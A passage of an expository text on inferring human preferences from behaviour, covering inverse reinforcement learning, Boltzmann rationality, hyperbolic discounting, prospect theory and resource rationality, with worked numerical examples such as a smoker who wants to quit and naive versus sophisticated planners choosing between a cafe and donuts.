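# Modelling biases, commitments and emotions when inferring human preferences from behaviour

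## The task of inferring what people want from imperfect behaviour

Preference inference is the problem of working out what people want from what they do. Economists estimate people's preferences from their purchases to predict how a new tax would change what they buy. Recommender systems pick posts and films based on past clicks. Roboticists use preference inference when a goal is easy to demonstrate but hard to write down, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the work in economics and machine learning and show that the two fields, which began separately, arrived at closely related mathematics. Cognitive scientists use similar models to explain how people infer one another's goals, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends this work.

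People do not reliably do what they want. They lose games they are trying to win and smoke after deciding to quit. Inferring preferences from behaviour therefore requires some account of how wants lead to actions, including mistaken ones, and different accounts can imply completely different preferences from the same behaviour.

### Preferences, reward functions and human models

In this literature, a preference is what a person wants, written as a ranking of outcomes or as numbers attached to them. *If We Succeed*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), uses the strictest version and defines preferences over "lotteries over complete futures", meaning gambles between different ways the rest of time might go. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justifies the use of numbers. It shows that if a person's rankings meet certain consistency conditions (for instance, someone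 who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), numbers can be assigned to outcomes so that the person always ranks the gamble with the higher expected number first.

No computer can handle complete futures, so researchers use a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action in a simplified world. This world is usually a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the rewards the person can expect afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less.

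Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. In a 1998 definition that Ramachandran and Amir (2007) repeat in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Russell described the problem as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and of what it senses, and a model of its environment. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published early algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they faced the difficulty that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because nothing the person does could then be a mistake.

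The word "optimising" in the 1998 definition also introduces an assumption about how a person's preferences produce their behaviour. Such an assumption can be called a human model. Perfect optimisation is the simplest human model, and it is plainly false for real people.

### From actions to a distribution over reward functions

Since one stretch of behaviour fits many reward functions, Ramachandran and Amir proposed that the machine should keep all of them, each with a probability. Bayes' rule says how to revise those probabilities as actions come in:

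P(reward function | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward function) × P(reward function)

The last term is the prior, the probability the machine assigns to each reward function before it observes anyone. For example, a prior can favour reward functions that are close to zero almost everywhere, because in many problems most states matter very little to the person. The middle term, the human model, gives the probability that a person with a given reward function would have acted as observed. It is the only link between behaviour and preference in the calculation.

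A machine can then act on the plan that is best for the probability-weighted average of the reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this minimises its expected loss, but Russell points out that averaging the reward functions is invalid when further evidence about the person's objectives is available.

For the middle term, most work uses Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially likelier:

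P(a) ∝ exp(β · value of a)

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person comes closer to choosing the best action every time. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another gives a relation that makes inference easy:

ln [P(a) / P(b)] = β · (value of a − value of b)

So the odds with which someone picks a over b reveal how much more they value it, once β is fixed.

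There are several arguments for this formula. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces it to an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, to the principle of assuming as little as possible beyond what the data require (maximum entropy), and to accounts in which finding the best option takes effort. Economists derive the same formula without assuming that anyone errs. Rawat and Rust explain that in this version each person chooses optimally, but the observer can't see some of what influences the choice. If the unseen part follows a certain bell-like distribution, the choices look Boltzmann-rational to the observer.

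Under either reading, the model treats whatever the reward function leaves unexplained as random. The probability of an action depends only on its value, so the model allows frequent small mistakes and rare large ones, but it cannot represent a mistake that leans in the same direction every time. Sometimes that hardly matters, as when predicting the routes of drivers, who mostly do want to get where they are going. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

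### The smoker

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a harder case, a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. To put numbers on a case of this kind, suppose that someone smokes on nine days out of ten and that each day is a fresh choice between smoking and abstaining. The odds of smoking are nine to one. With β = 1, the relation above implies that smoking is worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more to this person than abstaining. (The unit has no meaning of its own; 2.2 is just the gap that produces nine-to-one odds.)

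Suppose the human model also includes a temptation term of 3, a pull towards smoking that affects the choice but is not part of what the person wants. The choice now depends on the difference in value plus 3. This sum must still equal 2.2, because the person still smokes nine days in ten, so the difference in value is 2.2 − 3 = −0.8. The same ten days now imply that the person prefers abstaining, by about 0.8.

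Both human models predict smoking on 90 per cent of days, but they imply different actions for a helpful assistant. Under one model it should keep the cigarettes in stock, while under the other it might suggest nicotine patches. The temptation value of 3 is an assumption. The inferred preference reverses if temptation is above 2.2 but not if it is below, and we cannot tell which is the case from the count of days smoked.

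Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of belief. Suppose the machine assigns equal prior probability to just two reward functions, one in which smoking is worth 2 more than abstaining and one in which abstaining is worth 1 more. Under the plain Boltzmann model, a person with the first reward function smokes each day with probability 0.88, and a person with the second does so with probability 0.27. Nine days of smoking and one of abstaining then favour the first reward function by about 7,000 to 1. Adding the temptation term raises the two probabilities to 0.99 and 0.88, and the same ten days then favour the second reward function by about 6 to 1.

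More data makes the plain model's inference worse. After a hundred days at the same rate, the odds in favour of the preference for smoking exceed 10³⁸ to 1. Random errors cancel out over many observations, but systematic errors add up because they recur in a predictable direction, so a machine with the wrong model of humans becomes nearly certain of something false.

Assuming that the person is less rational does not help either. Halving β doubles the inferred preference for smoking, to 4.4, because an erratic person would need a stronger preference to smoke so regularly. No positive β changes the sign of the inferred preference. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) makes the more general point that a simulated person who chooses noisily according to a biased valuation is not Boltzmann-rational with respect to their real rewards at any β above zero.

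### How much the noise assumption costs

Psychologists have catalogued many systematic errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects (the wording of a choice changes the answer), loss aversion, anchoring on an irrelevant number, and misjudgement of very high and very low probabilities. Such errors can make it hard to predict what people will do as well as to infer what they want. In some of the environments tested in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), the standard Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than a random baseline.

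Standard practice in training language models on human comparisons between answers still uses a single overall noise level, β, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also still assumes that people plan over the entire future. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) replaced that assumption with limited foresight that varies from moment to moment. On new episodes of a simulated road-crossing task, the share of actions their model predicted correctly rose from 0.549 to 0.647, and in a simulated overtaking task it rose from 0.629 to 0.718.

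Those are gains in prediction, which is a weak test because, as the smoker shows, two models can predict behaviour equally well but imply different things about what the person wants. In *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person can only reproduce the person, including their bad habits. If a machine is to do better on someone's behalf than they would do themselves, only a model of their mistakes can identify which parts of their behaviour to discard. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair". He grants that a crude error model is enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it is enough for designing a city or running a company.

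### Russell's statement of the problem

Russell explained where the mistakes come from in a 2019 interview about his book *Human Compatible* on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. He began with limited computation. The Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo because he could not calculate the winning moves. Russell was fairly sure that Lee wanted to win, but an observer who assumed he was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose, "because that's what he did". The Boltzmann model only partly solves this problem, because a strong player's errors cluster in positions where the right move takes deep calculation and almost disappear where it is obvious. A single β for the whole game therefore doesn't accurately describe either kind of position.

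Russell then named myopia and weakness of will, as with the smoker, where people know what they ought to do but do something else. He also named emotion, which can lead people to act in anger and later regret it. That regret is also behaviour, and it bears on how to interpret the outburst.

Russell called the last item on his list "the biggest deviation from rationality that humans exhibit". People make every choice within a hierarchy of commitments, which are settled but revisable intentions that narrow the options a person considers. During the interview Russell could have taken out his phone and traded stocks, gone out to protest about climate change, or set fire to the building for the insurance. He kept answering questions because he had agreed to do the podcast, which he had agreed to because he had written the book, and so on up the hierarchy. As he described it, the full decision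 problem is which commands to send to some 600 muscles to get the best result for the rest of time, and nobody can solve that. The 2022 essay uses writing as its example. A writer commits to an essay, then picks a subtask such as the introduction, and only much later chooses words and keystrokes, rather than comparing every possible sequence of words, beginning with "aardvark aardvark aardvark".

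"Deviation" is perhaps an odd word for this, since Russell also says that people could not manage in the real world any other way. But it harms inference as much as an outright error would. The Boltzmann formula spreads probability over a set of options, and someone has to specify that set. If the machine includes stock trading among the things Russell might have done in that hour, it will treat every minute he talked as evidence that he prefers podcasts to money, although he never compared the two. It makes sense to ask why he answered a question one way rather than another, but Russell called it "a silly thing to wonder" why he wasn't trading stocks.

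### Why behaviour, and what counts as behaviour

Russell relies on behaviour despite these problems because he thinks the alternative is worse. The usual way to build an AI system is to write down an objective and have the machine pursue it, but he thinks people have very little chance of writing down their objectives completely and correctly, because they don't fully know them. For example, Russell has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he doesn't know whether he would like it. He therefore proposes three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

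The third principle is less restrictive than it sounds, because Russell counts almost everything as behaviour. He lists choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artefacts and social structures. In the interview he added every book and film people have made, and the silence of someone who is annoyed by a question. Content-selection algorithms on social media use far less evidence. They select content on the assumption that what users do on the platform fairly reflects what they want, but *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which the two differ.

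Treating speech as behaviour makes the smoker's remark "I want to quit" evidence of what they want, and it may be the evidence that the tally of days could not provide. But it also means that words have no special authority, and the machine has to interpret them through a human model, as it does other behaviour. A person may say that they want to quit because the doctor is listening. Similarly, a request for coffee is not an instruction to get coffee by any means. If the only petrol station for 250 miles has run out, the sensible response is to offer tea, because the request expressed a small part of a much larger set of preferences that the speaker never spelled out.

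Russell and his colleagues turned the three principles into a formal model, the assistance game, in which a person and a machine both work to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Unlike in plain IRL, the person knows that the machine is watching and may choose an action to teach it something.

Whether people's preferences can be inferred from their behaviour is disputed, though Russell thinks it is enough to assume that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one.

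### The steps of the task

A natural starting point is a bias that psychologists already understand, such as the pull of an immediate reward, which a modeller can write directly into the human model. Limits on planning, attention and experience come next because they determine which mistakes a person can make. Commitments need separate treatment from desires, starting with those people make to themselves, which organise action into subgoals, and then the joint commitments they hold with one another. Emotion both influences choices and gives clues to what someone cares about.

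Once the modeller has a model of human behaviour, they have to ask whether any amount of data could distinguish preferences from biases, and what happens to the inference if the model is wrong. They then have to decide which departures from rationality a machine should correct and which it should leave alone, a question that cannot be answered with statistics. These questions come before applying the results to language models and the assistants built on them, which now learn from human judgements on a large scale.

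## Writing a known bias into the human model

In the smoker example, the temptation value of 3 was an assumption, and the sign of the inferred preference depended on it. Evans and colleagues describe a way to avoid fixing such a number in advance. The modeller writes a program that chooses as a biased person would, but leaves the strength of the bias unknown. The modeller then works out which combinations of preferences, beliefs and bias would make the observed actions likely. The calculation still uses Bayes' rule, but each hypothesis now includes the person's beliefs and bias as well as their reward function. Their program allows for false beliefs and an excessive pull towards immediate rewards.

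### Discounting that reverses plans

Standard IRL uses exponential discounting, in which each extra day of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's value. Someone who discounts this way never changes their mind about two future rewards merely because time has passed. Real people do, for example when they plan to start a diet on Monday and then on Monday decide to start it next week. A common explanation is hyperbolic discounting, which values later rewards by a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens. Evans and colleagues multiply the value of a reward that is d steps away by

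1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how strongly the person discounts.

Suppose k = 1 and each step is a day. The person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only 110/2 = 55. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the preference reverses. The $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32 = 3.44, and the $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31 = 3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, the payments are again worth 55 and 100, so the person takes the $100.

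Few people are this impatient (someone with k = 1 would sell $100 due next month for about $3 today), but milder discounting also produces reversals. Setting the two values equal shows that the person changes their mind when the smaller payment is 10 − 1/k days away, which is nine days for k = 1 and five for k = 0.2. If k is below 0.1, the person always waits for the $110 and there is no reversal. So when someone abandons a plan helps show how strong their bias is.

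*Temptation* (2024) sets out a simpler version that economists often use. It discounts exponentially, then multiplies the value of everything that is not immediate by one extra factor. Economists call this factor β, but we call it b here because it is unrelated to the rationality parameter. With b = 0.5 and no other discounting, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person prefers the $100. When both payments are in the future, the $100 is worth 50 and the $110 is still worth 55, so the person prefers the $110.

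### Naive and sophisticated planners

The discount curve does not determine what a person will do, because that also depends on whether they see the reversal coming. A naive planner assumes that their future self will agree with their present plan. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts that their future self will be tempted. Evans and colleagues express both with one recursive formula:

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(a′; s′, d + 1)

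Here U(s, a) is the undiscounted reward for action a in state s, and d is how many steps ahead the person is imagining. The next state is s′ and the next action is a′. The person chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with EU as the value of each action, and at the moment of acting d is always zero. The two planners differ only in how they predict a′:

- The naive planner predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1, as if the later choice would look the same close up as it does from a distance.
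- The sophisticated planner predicts a′ using a delay of 0, which is the delay that will apply when the moment comes.

To show the difference, Evans and colleagues drew a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes the farther donut branch on the way, turns off and eats there. This is a poor plan whichever food she prefers, because she could have gone to the nearer donut branch or kept walking to the cafe. Beth, who has similar preferences, takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donuts.

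Some invented numbers reproduce both walks. Let k = 1, let donuts be worth 10 and let the cafe be worth 19.

| Destination | Steps from start | Value at start | Steps from fork | Value at fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut branch | 4 | 2.00 | – | – |
| Farther donut branch | 5 | 1.67 | 1 | 5.00 |
| Cafe by the short route | 7 | 2.38 | 3 | 4.75 |
| Cafe by the detour | 8 | 2.11 | – | – |

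Alice is naive. At the start, she values the cafe most, at 2.38, so she sets off by the short route. At the fork, the donuts are one step away and worth 5.00 to her, against 4.75 for the cafe, so she gives in and chooses the donuts. Beth is sophisticated and knows that the short route would end in donuts, so she values it at only 1.67. She takes the detour because she values it at 2.11, more than either the short route or the nearer donut branch.

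### Inferring preference and bias together

Suppose a machine sees Alice's walk and has to infer what she values. If it knows that donuts are worth 10 and that k = 1, the walk fits only if the cafe is worth between 16 and 20. Below 16 she would have gone straight to the nearer donut branch, and above 20 she would have resisted at the fork. With k = 0.5 the range becomes 15 to 16.7, and with k = 0.1 no value fits. The machine has to infer the strength of the bias and the preference together, because each limits what the other can be. Random errors blur these boundaries but don't remove the dependence.

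In Evans and colleagues' model, a hypothesis specifies the person's beliefs, the value of each restaurant, the discount strength k, the rationality parameter β, and whether the person discounts naively, with foresight, or not at all. Each restaurant has one value on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is especially tempting when it is close. The researchers gave every quantity a uniform prior over a limited range, divided the ranges into a grid, and computed the probability of each combination.

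They wrote the planners in WebPPL, a programming language in which the modeller describes how a person makes a choice and the software infers the likely causes of the choices observed. The modeller can add another bias by editing the description of the planner, without changing the inference procedure. Inference is computationally demanding because the software has to compute how each hypothetical person would plan. This is manageable on a small grid, but Rawat and Rust identify repeatedly solving the planning problem as one of the two main obstacles in the field.

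For Alice's walk, the model infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is a naive planner who values the cafe somewhat more than the donuts. In another example, a person eats donuts in two of three episodes and reaches the cafe by Beth's detour in the third. The model still assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. This probability rises if the prior makes very noisy choices less likely. A model without the bias infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as random error, so its predictions about future choices are vague.

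### Comparing the model with human judges

Alice and Beth are invented, so they have no true preferences to check these inferences against. Evans and colleagues instead compared the model's inferences with people's, reasoning that people have a lifetime of practice at explaining one another's behaviour in such simple settings.

In the first experiment, 120 subjects saw either Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier episodes suggesting that the person liked the cafe best. They rated possible explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above wanting variety, wanting a long walk or preferring donuts.

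The second experiment removed the earlier episodes and didn't say whether the person knew which shops were open. 31 subjects explained Alice's walk in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's. The researchers sorted the answers into categories matching parts of the model. The three most likely explanations for each walk were the same for the model and the subjects, and temptation ranked below false beliefs and ordinary preferences for both. Temptation ranks low here because it explains the walk only if the values fall in a narrow range, as the numbers above show.

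In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw the three episodes with two donut visits, and 27 of them (54 per cent) inferred a preference for the cafe, close to the model's 0.59. This is hardly distinguishable from an even split, so the experiment doesn't show that people generally infer that preference. It does count against the idea that people assume someone values most whatever they choose most often, since about half the subjects did not.

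Agreement with human judges is also a limited test, because people could make the same mistakes as the model when they judge one another. Evans and colleagues name a better standard as a priority for later work.

### False beliefs

A false belief could also explain Beth's detour, without any temptation. Suppose the noodle shop on her route is closed that day. Someone who wanted noodles and didn't know this would walk to the shop, find it shut and carry on to the cafe.

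To allow for this, Evans and colleagues give the imagined person a probability for each way the world might be. The person updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as they see more of the street, and plans according to what they believe rather than what is true. Beth's walk is evidence that she likes noodles a lot if she was confident that the noodle shop was open, but it isn't evidence of how much she likes them if she knew the shop was closed. The machine therefore has to infer belief and preference together, just as it did with preference and discounting. The explanation also affects how an assistant should help. If Beth was mistaken, it should tell her that the shop is closed, but if she was avoiding temptation, it should find her a route that doesn't go past donuts.

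A person's beliefs are easier to infer when their goal is obvious. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who could safely assume that a server wants to win the game. This let them infer from where players chose to serve how the players believed each serve would affect their chances. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the players' poor choices. Usually neither beliefs nor preferences are known, so economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that many machine-learning methods make the same assumption without stating it, and they call it "dubious".

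### Choice under risk

Even someone with accurate beliefs may not weight outcomes by their probabilities, as an expected-value calculation does. Asked to choose between $100 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $130, people tend to take the $100, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. The best-known account of such choices is prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more than equal gains, become less sensitive as amounts grow, and give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

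Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, put the theory into a human model for robots. Its value function replaces the real reward R with a perceived one:

v(R) = R^c for gains, and v(R) = −λ(−R)^c for losses

The exponent c is at most 1 and makes large amounts feel closer together. (Kwon and colleagues allow a different exponent for losses.) When λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains. A weighting function then replaces each probability p with a perceived one:

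w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is below 1, small probabilities seem larger than they are and large ones seem smaller. Kwon and colleagues use the later version of the theory, which applies the function to the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome. This stops the theory from favouring a gamble that is plainly worse. The person then chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using perceived values instead of real ones.

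Suppose c = 0.88 and γ = 0.61. The perceived value of the certain $100 is then 57.5, and that of the $130 is 72.5. An 80 per cent chance feels like 61 per cent, so the gamble is worth only about 44, and the person takes the $100. With these numbers, the choice is due almost entirely to the probability weighting, since without it the gamble would be worth 58.0, slightly more than the certain $100. But if c were below about 0.85, the value function alone would lead the person to take the $100, and the choice could simply reflect how much they care about an extra $30. We can't tell from one choice whether the person misjudges the odds or just has less use for additional money.

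The plain Boltzmann model is less flexible because, between two options, it can never give the one with the lower expected reward a probability above one half. It therefore can't represent people who reliably take the $100 unless the modeller changes their reward function.

### Learning a driver's attitude to risk

Changing how much someone values money can't explain every such choice. In the Ellsberg paradox, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People offered $10 for drawing a red ball prefer the first urn, which suggests that they expect fewer than 50 red balls in the second. Offered $10 for a black ball, they still prefer the first, which suggests that they expect more than 50 red balls in the second. No value for the $10 explains both preferences, because they imply contradictory beliefs about the second urn.

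*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) accounts for it by assuming that a person considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by the worst of them. If the second urn might contain anything from 30 to 70 red balls, a bet on either colour has a worst-case chance of 30 per cent, so the first urn is better for both bets.

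Their method infers this range from behaviour. It starts with every possible assignment of probabilities, assumes that each observed action was the person's best choice, and uses each action to rule out some assignments. If only assignments close to the true probabilities remain, the person is neutral about risk, and if almost all remain, they are planning for the worst. When the person's costs are also unknown, the method first estimates them from moments when the outcome is already settled and risk no longer matters.

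Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on ten people playing a driving game. Each player had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without overtaking it. Every two seconds the car in front made one of five moves at random, and it rarely braked. Some players dropped back just before each move in case the car braked, while others stayed close throughout. The researchers trained the model on one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another minute.

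The new model predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral one for eight of the ten players, by about 30 per cent in the best case. But for one player its error was twice the risk-neutral model's (11.6 against 5.6), because the method had ruled out almost no assignments, perhaps for lack of data. Averaged over all ten players, the two models' errors were nearly the same, at 5.9 and 6.0. The method is useful for cautious drivers, but a minute of data is not always enough to identify them. It also can't restore an assignment it has ruled out, so it can't adapt to a driver whose attitude changes.

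*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, an extended version by Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), let drivers plan for several random moves in a row and used a realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. There were again ten players, and the risk-sensitive model's advantage over the risk-neutral model was greatest where a collision was possible.

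Other researchers started from prospect theory. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes how to learn the parameters of a prospect-theory value function from a sequence of choices. *Gradient-based inverse risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* (2017) applies the approach to a model of ride-sharing passengers built with a company's prices and travel times.

### Robots that expect caution

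Kwon and colleagues investigated whether a robot with a better model of risk would be a better partner. They first asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Stopping meant a late fee, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. The researchers varied the chance of the light turning red (5 or 95 per cent), what they told participants about that chance, and whether there was a time limit.

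Most people stopped in every condition, even when the chance of a red light was only 5 per cent and driving on had the higher expected reward. The prospect-theory model matched these choices much better than the Boltzmann model. When the chance of a red light was 95 per cent and stopping was the right decision, the two models did equally well. When one option was far better than the other, people chose it 93 per cent of the time, so the bias mattered mainly in close decisions.

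These results are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers fitted both models to people's choices and then measured how well the models reproduced those same choices, which favours the model with more parameters. The prospect-theory model also attributes the stopping to an exaggerated fear of the ticket, but some people may stop because they don't want to run a red light. That would be a preference rather than an error, and a reward function that includes only fines leaves it out.

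A second task tested the models more directly, by having a robot act on their predictions. A person and a robot arm stacked cups into one of two towers. The stable tower earned 20 points and never fell, while the unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, for an average of 21. Most of the 50 people who answered an online survey chose the stable tower. In the laboratory, ten people worked with the robot and built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The robot with the Boltzmann model predicted that they would build the unstable one, and often reached for the cup they wanted. With the prospect-theory model, the pair finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. The laboratory study was small, with one recorded trial per person for each model.

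Choosing the stable tower lowered people's scores by just one point on average, so the bias mattered only because a robot that didn't account for it got in their way. Kwon and colleagues note that the robot had to be given the rewards and probabilities in advance, and that their user studies covered only single choices.

### What has followed

The robot study is six years old, and the donut experiments are ten. Researchers still use prospect theory to represent people. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) uses it to model people interacting with AI agents, and *KTO* (2024) applies the theory's value function to training language models.

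Prospect theory is less secure as a predictor of choices. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes a project by Peterson and colleagues that collected human decisions on more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. When trained on all the data, a neural network free to learn any pattern predicted these decisions better than every existing psychological theory, including prospect theory. However, a mixture of the classic theories did as well as the network and needed much less data.

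Work on discounting has continued mainly in economics. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) cites earlier studies that estimated present bias from decisions about mammograms, welfare benefits and insecticide-treated bed nets, and examines how far such choices can reveal the discounting of sophisticated planners. But Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that IRL generally can't learn enough about a hyperbolic discounter's rewards to identify the best course of action for them.

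Writing a known bias into the human model has not become standard practice. Kim and colleagues cite recent machine-learning methods that infer each person's discount rate, or add noise and bias to the rule by which people choose. But Rawat and Rust, in their August 2026 survey, still find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who don't optimise, or on telling whether poor choices come from false beliefs or from an inability to plan.

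### When a bias is worth writing in

Each bias added to the human model gives the robot more to estimate, and Kwon and colleagues warn that a robot with too little data may overfit. A bias is therefore worth including only if it is well measured, acts in a known direction and affects the choice at hand.

Preference reversals over time are well documented, but their cause is less clear. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) lists several rival explanations and adds one based on attention, and *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) shows that patience that varies at random can also produce reversals. These explanations may predict similar behaviour but imply different preferences. If a person's patience varies from day to day, correcting every donut visit for a constant pull towards donuts could overstate how much they like the cafe.

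Knowing a bias's direction is useful even when its strength is unknown. In the smoker example, the inferred preference for smoking was 2.2 minus the temptation value. If temptation can only push towards smoking, the preference is at most 2.2. This argument fails if the bias can go either way. *Temptation* notes that some people are biased towards the future, which in the economists' formula means a b above 1. A model that allowed only present bias would misread someone who keeps putting off a holiday they would enjoy, and might conclude that they don't want it.

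Whether a bias matters depends on what the machine will do with its inference. The cup-stacking robot needed to anticipate a bias that did people almost no harm. When a machine gives advice, the larger danger is that it steers people away from what they want. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) examines simulated people whose choices combine a fast, automatic process with a slow, deliberate one. Standard IRL could infer the wrong goals and recommend interventions that left these people worse off, whereas a version that modelled both processes recovered their goals.

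Even a well-chosen bias may not apply in new situations. Ho and Griffiths observe that decades of research have produced a long list of mistakes people make in particular circumstances, and that it is hard to know which will dominate in a new one. A modeller who has fitted hyperbolic discounting to restaurant visits and prospect theory to gambles still has to guess which, if either, applies when someone is choosing a pension.

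## Modelling limited planning, attention and experience

A modeller could ask what choosing a pension requires of a person, instead of guessing which bias will affect the choice. Comparing pensions means thinking about many possible futures, and nobody has time to think about all of them. Limits on time, attention and experience apply in every situation, so a model of human behaviour built on them might predict mistakes that psychologists have not yet catalogued.

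### A replacement for the list of biases

*We don't have a hundred biases, we have the wrong model* (2022), an economist's essay in the magazine Works in Progress, argues against collecting biases one by one. It calls the more than 200 entries on Wikipedia's list "200 deviations from the wrong model", the wrong model being perfect rationality, and compares them to the extra circles that Greek astronomers kept adding to planets' orbits to keep the Earth at the centre. Someone who chooses a poor pension might be loss averse, present biased or overconfident, and some entry on the list will explain whatever they choose. The list is also little help in predicting behaviour. When researchers tested 53 ways of getting people to go to the gym more often, the forecasts of health experts and behavioural practitioners were unrelated to the results.

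One proposed replacement is resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of scarce computation. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) defines the resource-rational strategy as the one that, among all those a given brain can carry out, maximises

expected value of the result − expected cost of the thinking

If thinking cost nothing, this would be ordinary rationality.

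In *Humans* (2019), the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths uses the idea to explain why people overestimate the chance of shark attacks and plane crashes. To judge a risk, a person can imagine a few possible outcomes and average them. If they imagine each outcome as often as it really happens, they will usually leave out the rare disaster. In Russian roulette with one bullet and six chambers, a person would have to imagine 38 rounds to have a 99.9 per cent chance of including the bullet. It is more efficient to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by how much they matter. If death matters 1,000 times as much as surviving the round, 99.5 per cent of imagined rounds include the bullet, so imagining one round is usually enough. But the person comes to think disasters are more common than they are.

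Ho and Griffiths describe a general way to derive such strategies, treating each step of thinking as an action that takes time or effort. The person stops when another step is no longer worth it. In one study, people chose between three snacks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. If each moment of looking gives a rough reading of how much they would like a snack, it makes sense to look longer at the ones they might choose. People did look longer at the snacks they valued more, so gaze is also evidence of preference.

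Griffiths draws the same lesson for machines that Russell drew from Lee Sedol's defeat. A machine with far more computing power than people would have to recognise that people have failed to cure cancer because it is hard, not because they don't want to.

### Objections to resource rationality

After Griffiths's talk, Robert Axelrod pointed out that people eat too much sugar and fat even when they know it is bad for them, which has nothing to do with limited calculation. Griffiths replied that he wasn't claiming limited calculation explains all poor choices. It also doesn't explain why smokers who want to quit keep smoking. A model of human behaviour may need both limits on thinking and a separate term for temptation.

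A more serious objection is that resource rationality can fit almost any behaviour if the modeller is free to choose the costs. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) defends the approach but acknowledges that a modeller can easily set the costs so that an agent picks a particular simple strategy. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) notes that different ways of representing the cost predict different behaviour, such as a rule of thumb in one case and a muted response to new evidence in another. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026), which is about language comprehension, argues that anyone who appeals to limited resources has to say what the limits are. It also helps if the researcher can measure those limits separately, as a chess clock measures thinking time.

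The effort of thinking also makes it harder to infer preferences. Suppose someone spends two minutes choosing a pension. They may find it very tiring to think about pensions, or they may not care much about having money in old age. We can't tell which from the two minutes, just as we couldn't tell from the number of cigarettes someone smoked whether they preferred to smoke or gave in to temptation.

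Most of the methods below avoid part of this problem because they assume only that people's thinking is limited, not that people make the best use of the thinking they can do.

### A chess player who misses a deep win

Suppose a chess player faces 20 positions, each with two sensible moves, one that wins and one that leads to a draw. In ten of them, the winning move is immediate checkmate, and the player always finds it. In the other ten, the win takes five moves and begins by giving up a rook, and the player never tries it.

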